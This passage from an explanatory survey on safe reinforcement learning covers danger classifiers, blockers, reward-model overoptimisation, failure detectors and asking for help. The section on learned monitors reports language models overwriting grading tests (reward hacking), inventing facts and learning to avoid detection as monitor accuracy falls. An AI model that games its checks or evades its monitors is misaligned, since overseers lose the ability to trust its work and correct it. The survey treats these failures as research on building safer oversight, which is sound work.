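The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is 50 times lower than the rate of 0.005 without oversight. But 16 million frames at the lower rate would still include about 1,600 deaths. The improvement suggests that bad labels caused part of the original failure, so the unfamiliar corner may not explain all of it.

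### Blocking compared with penalising

A blocker protects the agent no matter what the agent has forgotten. The Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 83 games. If a penalty is the only safeguard, every attempt succeeds. A blocker that missed 1 per cent of attempts at random would let one through about every 8,300 games. The designer also doesn't have to find the right fear factor, because a blocker's protection doesn't depend on the size of the penalty.

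However, a blocker works only if there is a safe action to substitute and enough time for it to take effect. It can stop the driver on the cliff road from turning the wheel towards the edge, but it cannot save a car that is already skidding. To prevent the skid, it would have to intervene much earlier, based on the car's speed and grip. Saunders and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing catastrophes that their agents could escape at the last moment.

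False alarms also have different effects under a blocker and a penalty. If a blocker wrongly flags the delivery robot's road, the robot can never reach the town, however large the reward there. With a penalty of less than 1.49, it would still go. A designer who lowers the threshold to avoid misses therefore loses more reward to false alarms with a blocker than with a modest penalty.

A designer can combine blocking with penalties, as Saunders and colleagues did. Their agents received a penalty for every blocked action and so learned to attempt fewer of them. These agents also improved faster and scored higher than agents trained with penalties alone, but the blocker had to stay in place permanently.

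### The cost of enough examples

The human's time depends on how often the agent attempts a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

total time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The agent was a beginner and attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that cautious would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break.

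A human has to watch for longer in games where the danger comes late. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a human would have to watch for two and a half years. The researchers suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early in training, which would supply examples while a human is still watching.

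Recent work on robots has reduced the human's share of the work by letting the rule for intervening change along with the agent. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. A learned scheduler switched control between the arm's own policy and one of two automatic helpers. The scheduler kept learning throughout, and it occasionally made the policy work unaided to keep its estimate of the policy's skill current.

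An earlier system, UniIntervene, learned from offline data when to intervene and then kept those estimates fixed. Its human intervention rate was 18.84 per cent and its average success rate was 83.67 per cent, compared with 0.77 per cent and 89.67 per cent for the adaptive scheduler. A human still had to be able to take over for safety. Lin and colleagues measured completed tasks and human effort, so their results don't show how many dangerous moves the scheduler would miss.

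### Optimising against a learned score

Language models provide evidence from much larger systems. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. A reward model adds reward and a danger classifier subtracts it, but in both cases training favours whatever the learned model rates as better or safer than it is.

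Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of humans and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. As the optimisation continued, the large model's score, which they treated as the true score, rose at first and then fell.

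One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. The true score then followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original. The constants α and β depend on the size and training of the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

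The density-ratio argument applies directly to best-of-n sampling, because no response can come up more than n times as often as it does in ordinary sampling. That limit still allows a great deal of damage. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad, but the reward model scores it above all others. With n = 1,000, the candidates will include a bad response 63 per cent of the time, and the reward model will select it.

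Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original responses had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited the damage but did not improve the true score at any given distance from those responses.

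How far can a designer safely let the model move? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit that depends on the amount of data. In their mathematical model, the average true gain is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons, p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread in true quality. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further adds nothing to the limit and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm grows slowly, so doubling the useful K means roughly squaring 2pM, for example from a thousand to a million.

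Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard, and it fitted closely. But the formula describes average quality and sets no limit on how often the optimised model gives a very bad response.

### Penalties from learned monitors

Researchers have also trained language models with penalties from learned monitors, classifiers that look for unwanted behaviour. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the non-profit FAR.AI, argued that such classifiers are most at risk when they supply the training signal, because training then rewards the main system for exploiting their errors. A classifier used only to check the finished system creates much less pressure to exploit its errors.

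Results from 2026 partly support this. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests that graded its code. Exploiting a loophole like this is called reward hacking. They penalised it using either a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, or a judge, a larger language model that reads the answer. With simple penalties from either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and some models learned to avoid detection instead of stopping.

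For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with accuracies of 70 and 90 per cent did at least as well as learned monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Random errors follow no pattern that training could exploit. The density-ratio argument leads to the same conclusion, since errors spread evenly over all answers stay equally common however the model's answers change.

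A simulated monitor with 90 per cent accuracy works because it makes hacking earn less reward than honest work. Code that compiles earns 0.5 and passing the tests earns another 3, while a flagged answer loses 3. A hack therefore earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt passes about 35 per cent of the time and is wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. If the accuracy is below 82.5 per cent, hacking earns more than honest work. A monitor's accuracy can start above that level and fall below it as the model changes.

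Learned monitors became less accurate during training. Four judges performed similarly on a fixed set of examples beforehand, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy. In three of the runs, the standard judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent. On another task, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. A probe that caught 68 per cent of the bad answers in its training data caught only about 30 per cent of those that appeared as the model learned to invent facts.

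The size of the penalty also mattered, and weak penalties had no effect on hacking. The researchers tested a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, which has the same form as the danger penalty. When they gave it twice the weight of the reward for correct code, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from the training data gave a weaker signal than penalising them. Some hacking remained when the monitor was a probe, and there was no benefit when it was a judge.

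Wong and colleagues had more success after they lowered the monitor's threshold, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. In the biography task, this judge reduced the rate of invented facts by 86 percentage points compared with no monitor, while the best probe reduced it by 9. In a medical task, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The judge reduced such agreement to the level of a model trained without that incentive, with no loss of performance.

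The researchers trained a probe on examples of the actual loophole, which they collected from three unmonitored programming runs. This probe also suppressed hacking, both when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. It is the closest parallel to a danger classifier trained on past failures, and it succeeded against the same failure, on the same task, that it was trained on.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) tested a penalty of the same form as the danger penalty, R − λψ, where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and ψ is a learned score for cheating between 0 and 1. Late in extended training with λ = 1, the models cheated in 0.0 per cent of attempts and passed honestly in 21.3 per cent. Under another learned penalty, they cheated in 50.9 per cent and passed honestly in 12.5 per cent.

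With λ = 0.5, however, the *HACKTRACE* penalty did worse than its rival. Part of the reason may be that the penalty was too small. If cheating always passes the tests and the classifier gives it a score of 1, a cheating model still gets a reward of 0.5 per attempt, while an honest model that passes one time in five averages 0.2. At that fear factor, cheating would be the better choice even with a perfect classifier. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same arithmetic applied to the rival penalty, which did better.

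## Known kinds of failure in new surroundings

The agents in the previous section changed their behaviour while their surroundings stayed the same. A classifier may also have to work in new surroundings, as when a robot moves from a laboratory to a kitchen, or a language model receives a harmful request in unfamiliar wording. Researchers call any difference between the states a classifier was trained on and those it is used on a distribution shift. In the easier kind of shift, only the layout, appearance or task changes, and the training data already include the same kind of danger, such as lava or a collision.

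A danger classifier can miss a known kind of failure when the surroundings change. Suppose a toy car's classifier has learned from crashes on one bend that speed 8 is dangerous. On a tighter bend, the car leaves the road at speed 6, but the classifier rates that speed as safe because speed is its only input. A designer could add the tightness of the bend as a second input, but if every training crash happened on the same bend, the classifier could not learn how tightness affects the danger. It would need crashes from bends of different tightness.

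In the experiments that follow, the number of different surroundings a classifier needed depended on how much the new surroundings differed from the old ones, how long after the fatal action the failure came, and how many false alarms the designer was willing to accept.

### Lava on unseen maps

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on a limited number of maps and tested them on new ones. Each map was a 5×5 grid containing the agent, one lava cell and one goal. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping on the lava, and 0 if it had done neither after 50 steps. The rules stayed the same, so new maps differed only in where things were. In a harder version, the agent saw only the 3×3 area around it and uncovered the rest of the map as it moved. At test time, the agent had one attempt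 at each map and could not learn from it. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, and stepping on the lava as a catastrophe.

Even after training on 1,000 maps, a standard DQN could perform perfectly on those maps and still step on the lava in new ones. Leaving walls aside, three objects can occupy 25 cells in 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways, so 1,000 maps cover about 7 per cent of the possibilities. A person would need only a few maps to learn to avoid the lava. The network's design probably explains much of this difference. It received the picture as one long list of pixel values, with separate weights for each position, so lava in the top left corner and lava in the bottom right were unrelated inputs until training connected them.

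Kenton and colleagues tried several remedies, including an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately. They trained nine DQNs from different random starting weights and had the agent act on the average of their Q-values. Averaging helps to the extent that the networks make different mistakes. If each of nine networks chose a fatal action in 20 per cent of unfamiliar situations, independently of the others, a majority would do so in only 2 per cent. Networks trained on the same maps are not independent, so the real gain is smaller. In one example from the study, one of the nine networks would have walked into the lava, but the average favoured a different move.

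Another remedy was a blocker like the one in *Trial without Error*, but with no human involved. During training, the researchers recorded every state and action and whether a catastrophe followed. Once the agent had finished learning, they trained a classifier on these records. On a new map, the blocker rejected any action whose predicted risk was above a threshold, and the agent tried its next-best action instead. If the blocker rejected every action, the attempt ended.

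The ensemble and the blocker both reduced catastrophes significantly, even with very few training maps. But with more than 100 training maps, the agent with the blocker solved fewer new maps than the plain DQN. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker was raising too many false alarms. That would also explain why the blocker hurt performance only with more maps. An agent trained on ten maps solves few new ones anyway, so false alarms spoil fewer successful attempts than they would for a better agent.

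A danger penalty could not have replaced the blocker during these tests, because a penalty works only through learning and these agents were no longer learning. A penalty applied during training helps on a new map only if the caution the agent learned from it carries over. This is the same generalisation problem, but in the Q-network.

### A fall that begins with a jump

Kenton and colleagues then tested agents in CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels, where the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. They removed every obstacle except lava. For each training set of 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, they trained five agents with PPO and combined them, either by majority vote or by averaging their action preferences. Neither combination was significantly safer on new levels than a single agent, although there was a slight improvement with 10 training levels.

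They suspect that the timing of the danger made the difference. In the gridworld, the catastrophe comes one step after the fatal action. In CoinRun, the agent lands in the lava several steps after jumping and cannot avoid it once in the air. To recognise a bad jump on a new level, a network has to predict where the jump will end, while in the gridworld it only has to check the next cell.

The two experiments differ in other ways too. In CoinRun, the agent received −5 both for falling into the lava and for running out of time, so apart from any discounting, the rewards gave it no incentive to choose the harmless failure. In the gridworld, running out of time carried no penalty. The CoinRun agents also trained on at most 200 levels. Either difference could have made the agents less safe, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the delay.

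The CoinRun experiments also didn't include a blocker. One built like the gridworld blocker would probably have failed. If a fatal jump lasted six steps, the training records would attach the catastrophe to the last action before landing, when the agent was already falling, and label the jump itself as safe. The blocker would learn to reject harmless button presses in mid-air. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their blocker can't help with actions that make a catastrophe inevitable many steps later. Intrinsic fear handles such a delay better during training. With a fear radius of 5, its danger buffer would contain all five states in which the agent is in the air, so the penalty would apply directly to the decision to jump.

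Since the ensemble did not make the agents safer, the researchers tested whether it could at least tell them when to call for help. Each of the five agents has its own estimate of how much reward will follow from a state. Let μ be the average of the five estimates and σ their standard deviation, which is large when they disagree. The agent asks a human to intervene when the combination

U = αμ + βσ

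crosses a threshold, where α and β are fixed weights. The researchers checked these warnings on 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on 10 levels, including the disagreement σ made it easier to predict a fall one step ahead. It helped less when the task was to predict a fall within ten steps, and also less for agents that had trained on 25 levels. Whatever the weights, falls were much easier to predict one step ahead than ten.

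However, the agent is already in the air one step before a fall. If nothing can save it by then, a human who takes over can't either. The most accurate warnings therefore came too late to be useful, like those of the Cart-Pole classifiers that flagged only the last five moves before a failure.

A monitor can warn earlier if it rates an action before the agent takes it. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for robots. They first trained a detector on successful and failed runs to estimate the current risk from what the robot sees. They then trained a predictor to estimate future risk by forecasting how the detector's internal representation of the scene would change if the robot carried out a proposed action. They report a good balance between accuracy and early warning, both in simulation and on real robots. But the predictor, like the detector, has to be accurate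 in new surroundings. In CoinRun, such a monitor would rate a jump while the agent was still on the ground, so the predictor would have to forecast where the jump ends on levels it has never seen.

### Preparing for a wider car

An agent may do better if it knows that its surroundings are new. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) compares such an agent to an experienced driver in a rental car, who drives slowly and turns wide until she knows how the car responds. The paper's method, CARL, works in two phases.

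In the first phase, the agent practises in many simulated environments where crashes do no harm. The environments differ in some property that the agent cannot observe directly, such as the width of its car. An ensemble of networks learns to predict the next state and whether it will be catastrophic. In the second phase, the agent enters a new environment where crashes matter. At each step, it considers many possible sequences of actions, predicts their outcomes, and chooses the sequence A with the highest value of

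R(A) − λg(A)

where R(A) is the predicted reward and g(A) adds up the predicted risk of each state along the way. The risk of a state is the share of networks whose estimated probability of catastrophe exceeds a threshold. If two of five networks exceed it at one step and four of five at the next, those two steps add 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 to g(A). The agent carries out the first action, plans again, and uses its new experience to improve its predictions.

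The formula resembles intrinsic fear's danger penalty, but the agent applies it when choosing actions rather than when learning from them, so the penalty works from the first step in a new environment. Disagreement within the ensemble also makes the agent more cautious, because part of the penalty still applies when a situation is unfamiliar and only some of the networks predict a crash.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four tasks and compared it with other methods, including an agent that used the same kind of learned model without the penalty. The table shows the most distant test environment for each task.

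| Task | Practice environments | New environment | Result with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.5 | Failed in nearly every episode, but later than other methods |
| Driving round a corner | Car width 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.2 | Fewest collisions, and the only method to complete the turn |
| Running on two legs | Various joints disabled | Front foot disabled | Fewest catastrophes and highest reward |
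| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.029 | Fewer drops than without the penalty |

In the pole and driving tasks, caution slightly reduced reward when the new environment was within the range the agent had practised on. It helped as the environments became less familiar, but only up to a point. With poles of 1.5 or longer, about twice the longest practice pole, nearly every method failed in every episode, and the penalty only delayed the failure.

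The driving result is surprising, because a classifier that had learned the practice data perfectly would be wrong about the wider car. A car crashes when it touches the edge of the road. If the car's position refers to its centre, a car 0.1 wide touches the edge when its centre is 0.05 away, and a car 0.2 wide touches it from 0.1 away. Positions between those distances were safe for every practice car but are collisions for the new one. The cautious agent probably succeeded because its predicted risk rose gradually towards the edge. It drove more slowly and took wider turns, sometimes so wide that it had to back up to finish, which left more room than any practice car had needed. Driving this way might not have prevented crashes on a narrower road.

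On the pole task, the penalty also made the cart more likely to run off the end of the rail, because the cautious agent used much more of the rail to keep the pole upright.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without a catastrophe classifier. It judged each plan only by the rewards in the worse half of its predicted outcomes. In the running task, it scored about 750, compared with about 1,400 for the version with the classifier, and in the hand task it dropped the balls more often at every size. The agent evidently got information from labelled catastrophes that it did not get from low reward alone.

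### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

More recent robots face larger shifts, because designers expect them to follow instructions they have never received. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and outputs movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed on 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 per cent at unfamiliar ones. A failure detector is therefore most useful on tasks for which nobody has collected examples of failure.

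*SAFE* is a detector that takes the robot model's internal activity as input instead of the camera image. A small network turns the activity at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total of these numbers. Training raises the score on failed runs and lowers it on successful ones. The labels record only whether a run failed, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong.

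The researchers trained the detector on some tasks and tested it on others. In LIBERO-10, a simulated set of ten household tasks, they trained on seven, with 30 runs of each. On a real robot arm, they collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks and held out three tasks. The figures below are the percentage chance that the detector scores a failed run higher than a successful one, so 50 is no better than guessing. OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST are robot models, and SimplerEnv is a second simulator.

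| Robot model and setting | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 90.1 | 80.4 |
| π₀, SimplerEnv | 89.5 | 84.8 |
| π₀-FAST, real arm | 86.8 | 64.2 |

In simulation, the average fell only from 81.4 to 78.0. On the real arm, the detector lost most of its advantage over guessing but still did better than every alternative in the study. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the drops, because the researchers chose the detector's settings based on its performance on familiar tasks.

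The detector did much better in simulation because π₀-FAST mostly failed in the same way in LIBERO-10, with unstable movements that carried the arm into odd positions and out of the camera's view. A detector that has learned this one sign can use it on any task. The tasks on the real arm were more varied, and *SAFE* suggests that their failures had no common pattern. The arm might freeze, miss an object or let it slip. An unfamiliar task can therefore bring unfamiliar ways of failing, which makes it harder to tell a known failure in new surroundings from a new kind of failure.

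The drop from 86.8 to 64.2 greatly increases false alarms. If the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of the same width, a detector set to catch 80 per cent of failures would interrupt about 23 per cent of successful runs on familiar tasks and about 63 per cent on unfamiliar ones. An operator would soon switch it off, and a robot penalised for each alarm would be penalised in most of its successful runs on unfamiliar tasks.

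Choosing the threshold carefully can't fix this. *SAFE* sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses the scores of past successful runs to find a level that new ones will rarely exceed. If the designer accepts false alarms on 15 per cent of successful runs, the method guarantees roughly that rate, provided the new runs come from the same distribution as the old ones. On unfamiliar tasks they may not, and false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of the five settings. The accuracy theorem in the previous section has the same weakness.

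The detector often gave its warnings early. For π₀-FAST in LIBERO-10, it flagged 40 per cent of the failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved. It was probably responding to a situation that the robot handles badly, since there was not yet any mistake to detect. Such a warning would help a human decide whether to take over, but it would be much less useful as a danger penalty, because a score that is high from the start, whatever the robot does, does not indicate which action to avoid.

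Newer work gives detectors a harder test or prepares them for the shift in advance. *FailureSpot* (2026) reverses the proportions, training on three tasks and testing on seven, and tries to identify when each failure begins. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on *SAFE* and studies whether training and calibrating a detector on deliberately altered situations makes it more robust. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) does without failed runs and scores about 78 on six real tasks, but this figure can't be compared directly with the 64.2 above because the robots and tasks differ.

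### Language models on new tests of an old failure

A learned monitor for a language model can lose accuracy in the same way, as the probe did in Wong and colleagues' biography task. But the model in that task was also being trained against the probe, so its new answers were not an independent test of the probe's accuracy.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides a cleaner test of a related question, whether a model that has been trained out of a bad behaviour on some tests also avoids it on others. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to invent training methods for small open models. Each set of agents worked on one of ten failures, such as deception, inventing facts, or complying with a jailbreak, which is a harmful request disguised to get past the model's training. The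 agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from them.

The hidden benchmarks differed from the visible ones to varying degrees. For jailbreaks, the hidden benchmark used an unfamiliar family of disguises and a different grading method. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is reading, the hidden benchmark moved to a setting where the model uses software tools. For power seeking, it only used new games from a collection the agents were already working on. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the failures in conversations where another AI improvised new scenarios.

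Variety in training mattered here too. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A model can do well on one benchmark by learning its format, just as the toy car's classifier can handle one bend by learning a single speed.

The safer models may have become less useful. Their scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, including jailbreaks and deception. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed the researchers' check for lost abilities. But if the training had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. In later experiments on larger models, the researchers also rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests, the equivalent of false alarms.

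All these tests covered only the failure that the training had targeted. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can make another worse. For example, training a model to answer consistently can reinforce bad tendencies it already has. So when they had an agent train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they measured all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse.

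## Kinds of failure never observed

Every kind of failure in the previous section had happened before, though on other maps, in other tasks or in other wording. An agent can also fail in a way that nobody has recorded. Its danger classifier still scores the states that lead to the new failure, but it bases those scores on other kinds of failure.

### Two environments with the same record

Suppose a delivery robot has fallen off ledges and run into walls, and its danger classifier has learned from those accidents. The robot then reaches a frozen lake it has never crossed. Its known route is worth 20 points. A route across the lake is worth 40 if the ice holds and nothing if it breaks.

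1. The classifier's labels come only from states that the robot has visited. None of those states was on the ice.
2. Two environments can match in everything the robot has recorded and still differ on the lake. In one the ice is thick, and in the other it is thin.
3. A learning method that receives the same records produces the same classifier, and so the same behaviour, in both environments.
4. If the robot crosses, it is lost where the ice is thin. If it stays off the lake, it gives up 20 points where the ice is thick.

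No method can therefore be guaranteed to do well in both environments. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a robot that crosses with probability p loses 20(1 − p) points on average if the ice is thick and 20p if it is thin, so it loses at least 10 in one of the two. A larger fear factor doesn't help either, because it multiplies a score that is the same in both environments.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) proves a version of it. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work at one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input. Suppose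 every input the agent sees lies at distance T from the familiar one, and there are two possible environments. Committing always earns 1 in the first and 1 − LT in the second.

With L = 1 and T = 1,000, a single commitment in the bad environment loses 999 points, while never committing in the good one gives up 1,000. Abstaining reveals nothing, so the agent's first commitment can't depend on which environment it is in. If both are equally likely, it loses at least 499.5 points on average. (The last line of the printed proof multiplies by a probability that could be zero. The step is unnecessary, because a weighted average is never below the smaller of its terms, and the theorem stands.)

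### Flat, empty and frozen

One objection is that real environments are more regular than this. Nobody designs their unvisited parts to make a robot fail, and classifiers do extrapolate, as the gridworld agents did when they avoided lava on new maps. If similar states are similarly dangerous, the second premise is false for any state close enough to a recorded one.

But then the measure of similarity has to be right about dangers with a different cause. The robot's classifier has learned from falls and collisions that steep edges and nearby objects are dangerous, so it rates a frozen lake, which is flat and empty, as one of the safest places it has seen. The pattern it learned is real, but following it leads the robot onto the ice. The lava results don't test this, because the lava killed the agent in the same way on every map.

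Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption of similarity with an example from medicine. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk does jump at 3 mm, they argue, a better description would place the two spots far apart. That is true, but only someone who knows about the jump can choose that description. For a danger nobody has observed, the designer has to hope that the existing description already separates the safe cases from the dangerous ones.

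The argument from two environments shows that a classifier's good record on old dangers can't guarantee success on new ones, and that any guarantee has to come from an assumption about the world. It doesn't show that the classifier will fail on new dangers.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

In the cases so far, the agent reached an unvisited region by chance. An agent that maximises reward also searches for such regions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, named the resulting problem the nearest unblocked strategy. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site where he published, penalising a bad plan X may lead an optimiser to choose the plan most like X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

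Suppose plan X earns 100 points, a close variant X′ earns 95, and a harmless plan earns 60. Both X and X′ end in a catastrophe that the reward doesn't count, but only X is on record. If the classifier scores X at 1 and the other two at 0, a fear factor of 50 reduces X to 50 points and the agent chooses X′. Increasing the fear factor would not change that choice. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour was probably a high-value one under the original reward. Its neighbours are likely to share whatever earned it a high reward. The Road Runner agent's new way of dying was one such neighbour.

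A learned classifier does better than a fixed list because it also gives high danger scores to near copies of X. But training still favours high-reward plans that the classifier misses, and a plan that fails from a new cause could well be one of them. The agent may therefore find such a plan even if nearly all unrecorded plans are harmless.

### Permitting only the known good

A designer can instead forbid by default anything that experience has not shown to be safe. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the choice with a guessing game. Someone has a set of numbers in mind and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. Many rules fit these answers, and some allow far more numbers than others.

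| Rule | Numbers from 1 to 30 that it permits |
|---|---|
| Everything except 4, 14 and 28 | 27 |
| All odd numbers | 15 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

The rule in the top row penalises numbers known to be bad, while the one in the bottom row permits only numbers known to be good. If 22 turns out to be deadly, only the top rule lets it through. But every rule that stops at 19 also excludes 23, even if 23 would have been the most valuable number of all.

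The argument from two environments still applies if the robot may enter only states known to be safe. This restriction fixes in advance which loss to accept, because the robot will never cross the lake, however thick the ice. That is sensible if drowning is far worse than a long detour. Taken literally, though, the restriction would stop a robot with a camera from doing anything, since it never sees exactly the same image twice. The robot still needs a rule for deciding which new states are close enough to the old ones.

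### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent that notices it is in an unfamiliar state can ask someone who may know more. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment and is never reset, but can ask a mentor at any step what the mentor would do. They define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state. If the agent falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided, its regret therefore keeps growing until the end of the run.

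The agent keeps a list of the unfamiliar states in which it asked, with the mentor's answers. At each step:

1. A learned rule proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest state on its list where the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

It also asks at randomly chosen steps, which supplies data for training the rule.

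The central assumption, local generalisation, is that using the mentor's answer for state s′ in state s, instead of the right answer for s, changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states. The proof also requires that the agent can measure these distances perfectly and knows a sufficiently simple family of policies that includes the mentor's. In addition, either the probability distribution of the next state must be spread widely enough, or the family must meet a stricter standard of simplicity.

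For a state with n dimensions and a run of T steps, Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). They prove that regret and the number of questions then both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T. Over a long enough run, the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks a question approaches zero.

"Long enough" can be very long. The table gives the algorithm's settings for a run of a million steps.

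| Dimensions of the state | Familiarity threshold ε | Steps with a random question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.52 | 72% |

Whether 0.52 is near or far depends on the scale of the state space. If each of the 20 coordinates runs from 0 to 1, two random states are about 1.8 apart, and a ball of radius 0.52 fills about one twenty-millionth of the space. A million answers would cover at most 5 per cent of it, so an agent that explored the space evenly would have to ask at nearly every step. If the coordinates run only from 0 to 0.1, no two states are more than 0.45 apart, so a single answer makes the whole space familiar for that action.

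Smaller units don't make the agent safer, because L grows as the distances shrink. With L = 1, acting on an answer given for a state 0.52 away could raise the probability of a catastrophe by up to 52 percentage points. In two dimensions, the threshold of 0.01 limits the increase to one percentage point. An agent whose states stay in a small part of the space would need to ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than linear when n is large, that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and that perfect detection of unfamiliar states is an open problem.

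The mentor also has to know about the danger. A mentor who has never seen thin ice might send the robot across a frozen lake. The robot would fall through, but its regret relative to the mentor would be zero, because the mentor would have fallen through too.

### Abstaining without a mentor

There may be too few human mentors for the number of machines in use. Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with the option to abstain, or do nothing, in the same setting as their impossibility result. Their algorithm defines a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar input and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each one until the results show that doing so is harmful there.

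The agent therefore still learns by making mistakes, but the loss from each one is limited. For a million steps the radius is 13.8, so with L = 1 the agent can't lose much more than 14 points on any commitment. An agent that ignores distance has no such limit. Liaw and Plaut prove that if inputs can lie so far away that their average distance is infinite, any algorithm that always commits on the first step can have infinite expected regret.

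If the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret per step tends to zero. Leaving out constants, the bound on total regret is

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of inputs beyond ln T)

The second term is the loss from tasks left undone. If 5 per cent of inputs lie outside the trusted region, the agent may lose as many as 50,000 points in a million steps. The other term is large even in two dimensions, at about 83 million points over a million steps, whereas an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million. This term falls below T only at about 10²⁰ steps, although the actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

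The method also works only if there is a safe way to do nothing. A delivery robot can stop on the pavement, but the crew of an aircraft over the ocean has to keep flying it.

### Pessimism about unprecedented events

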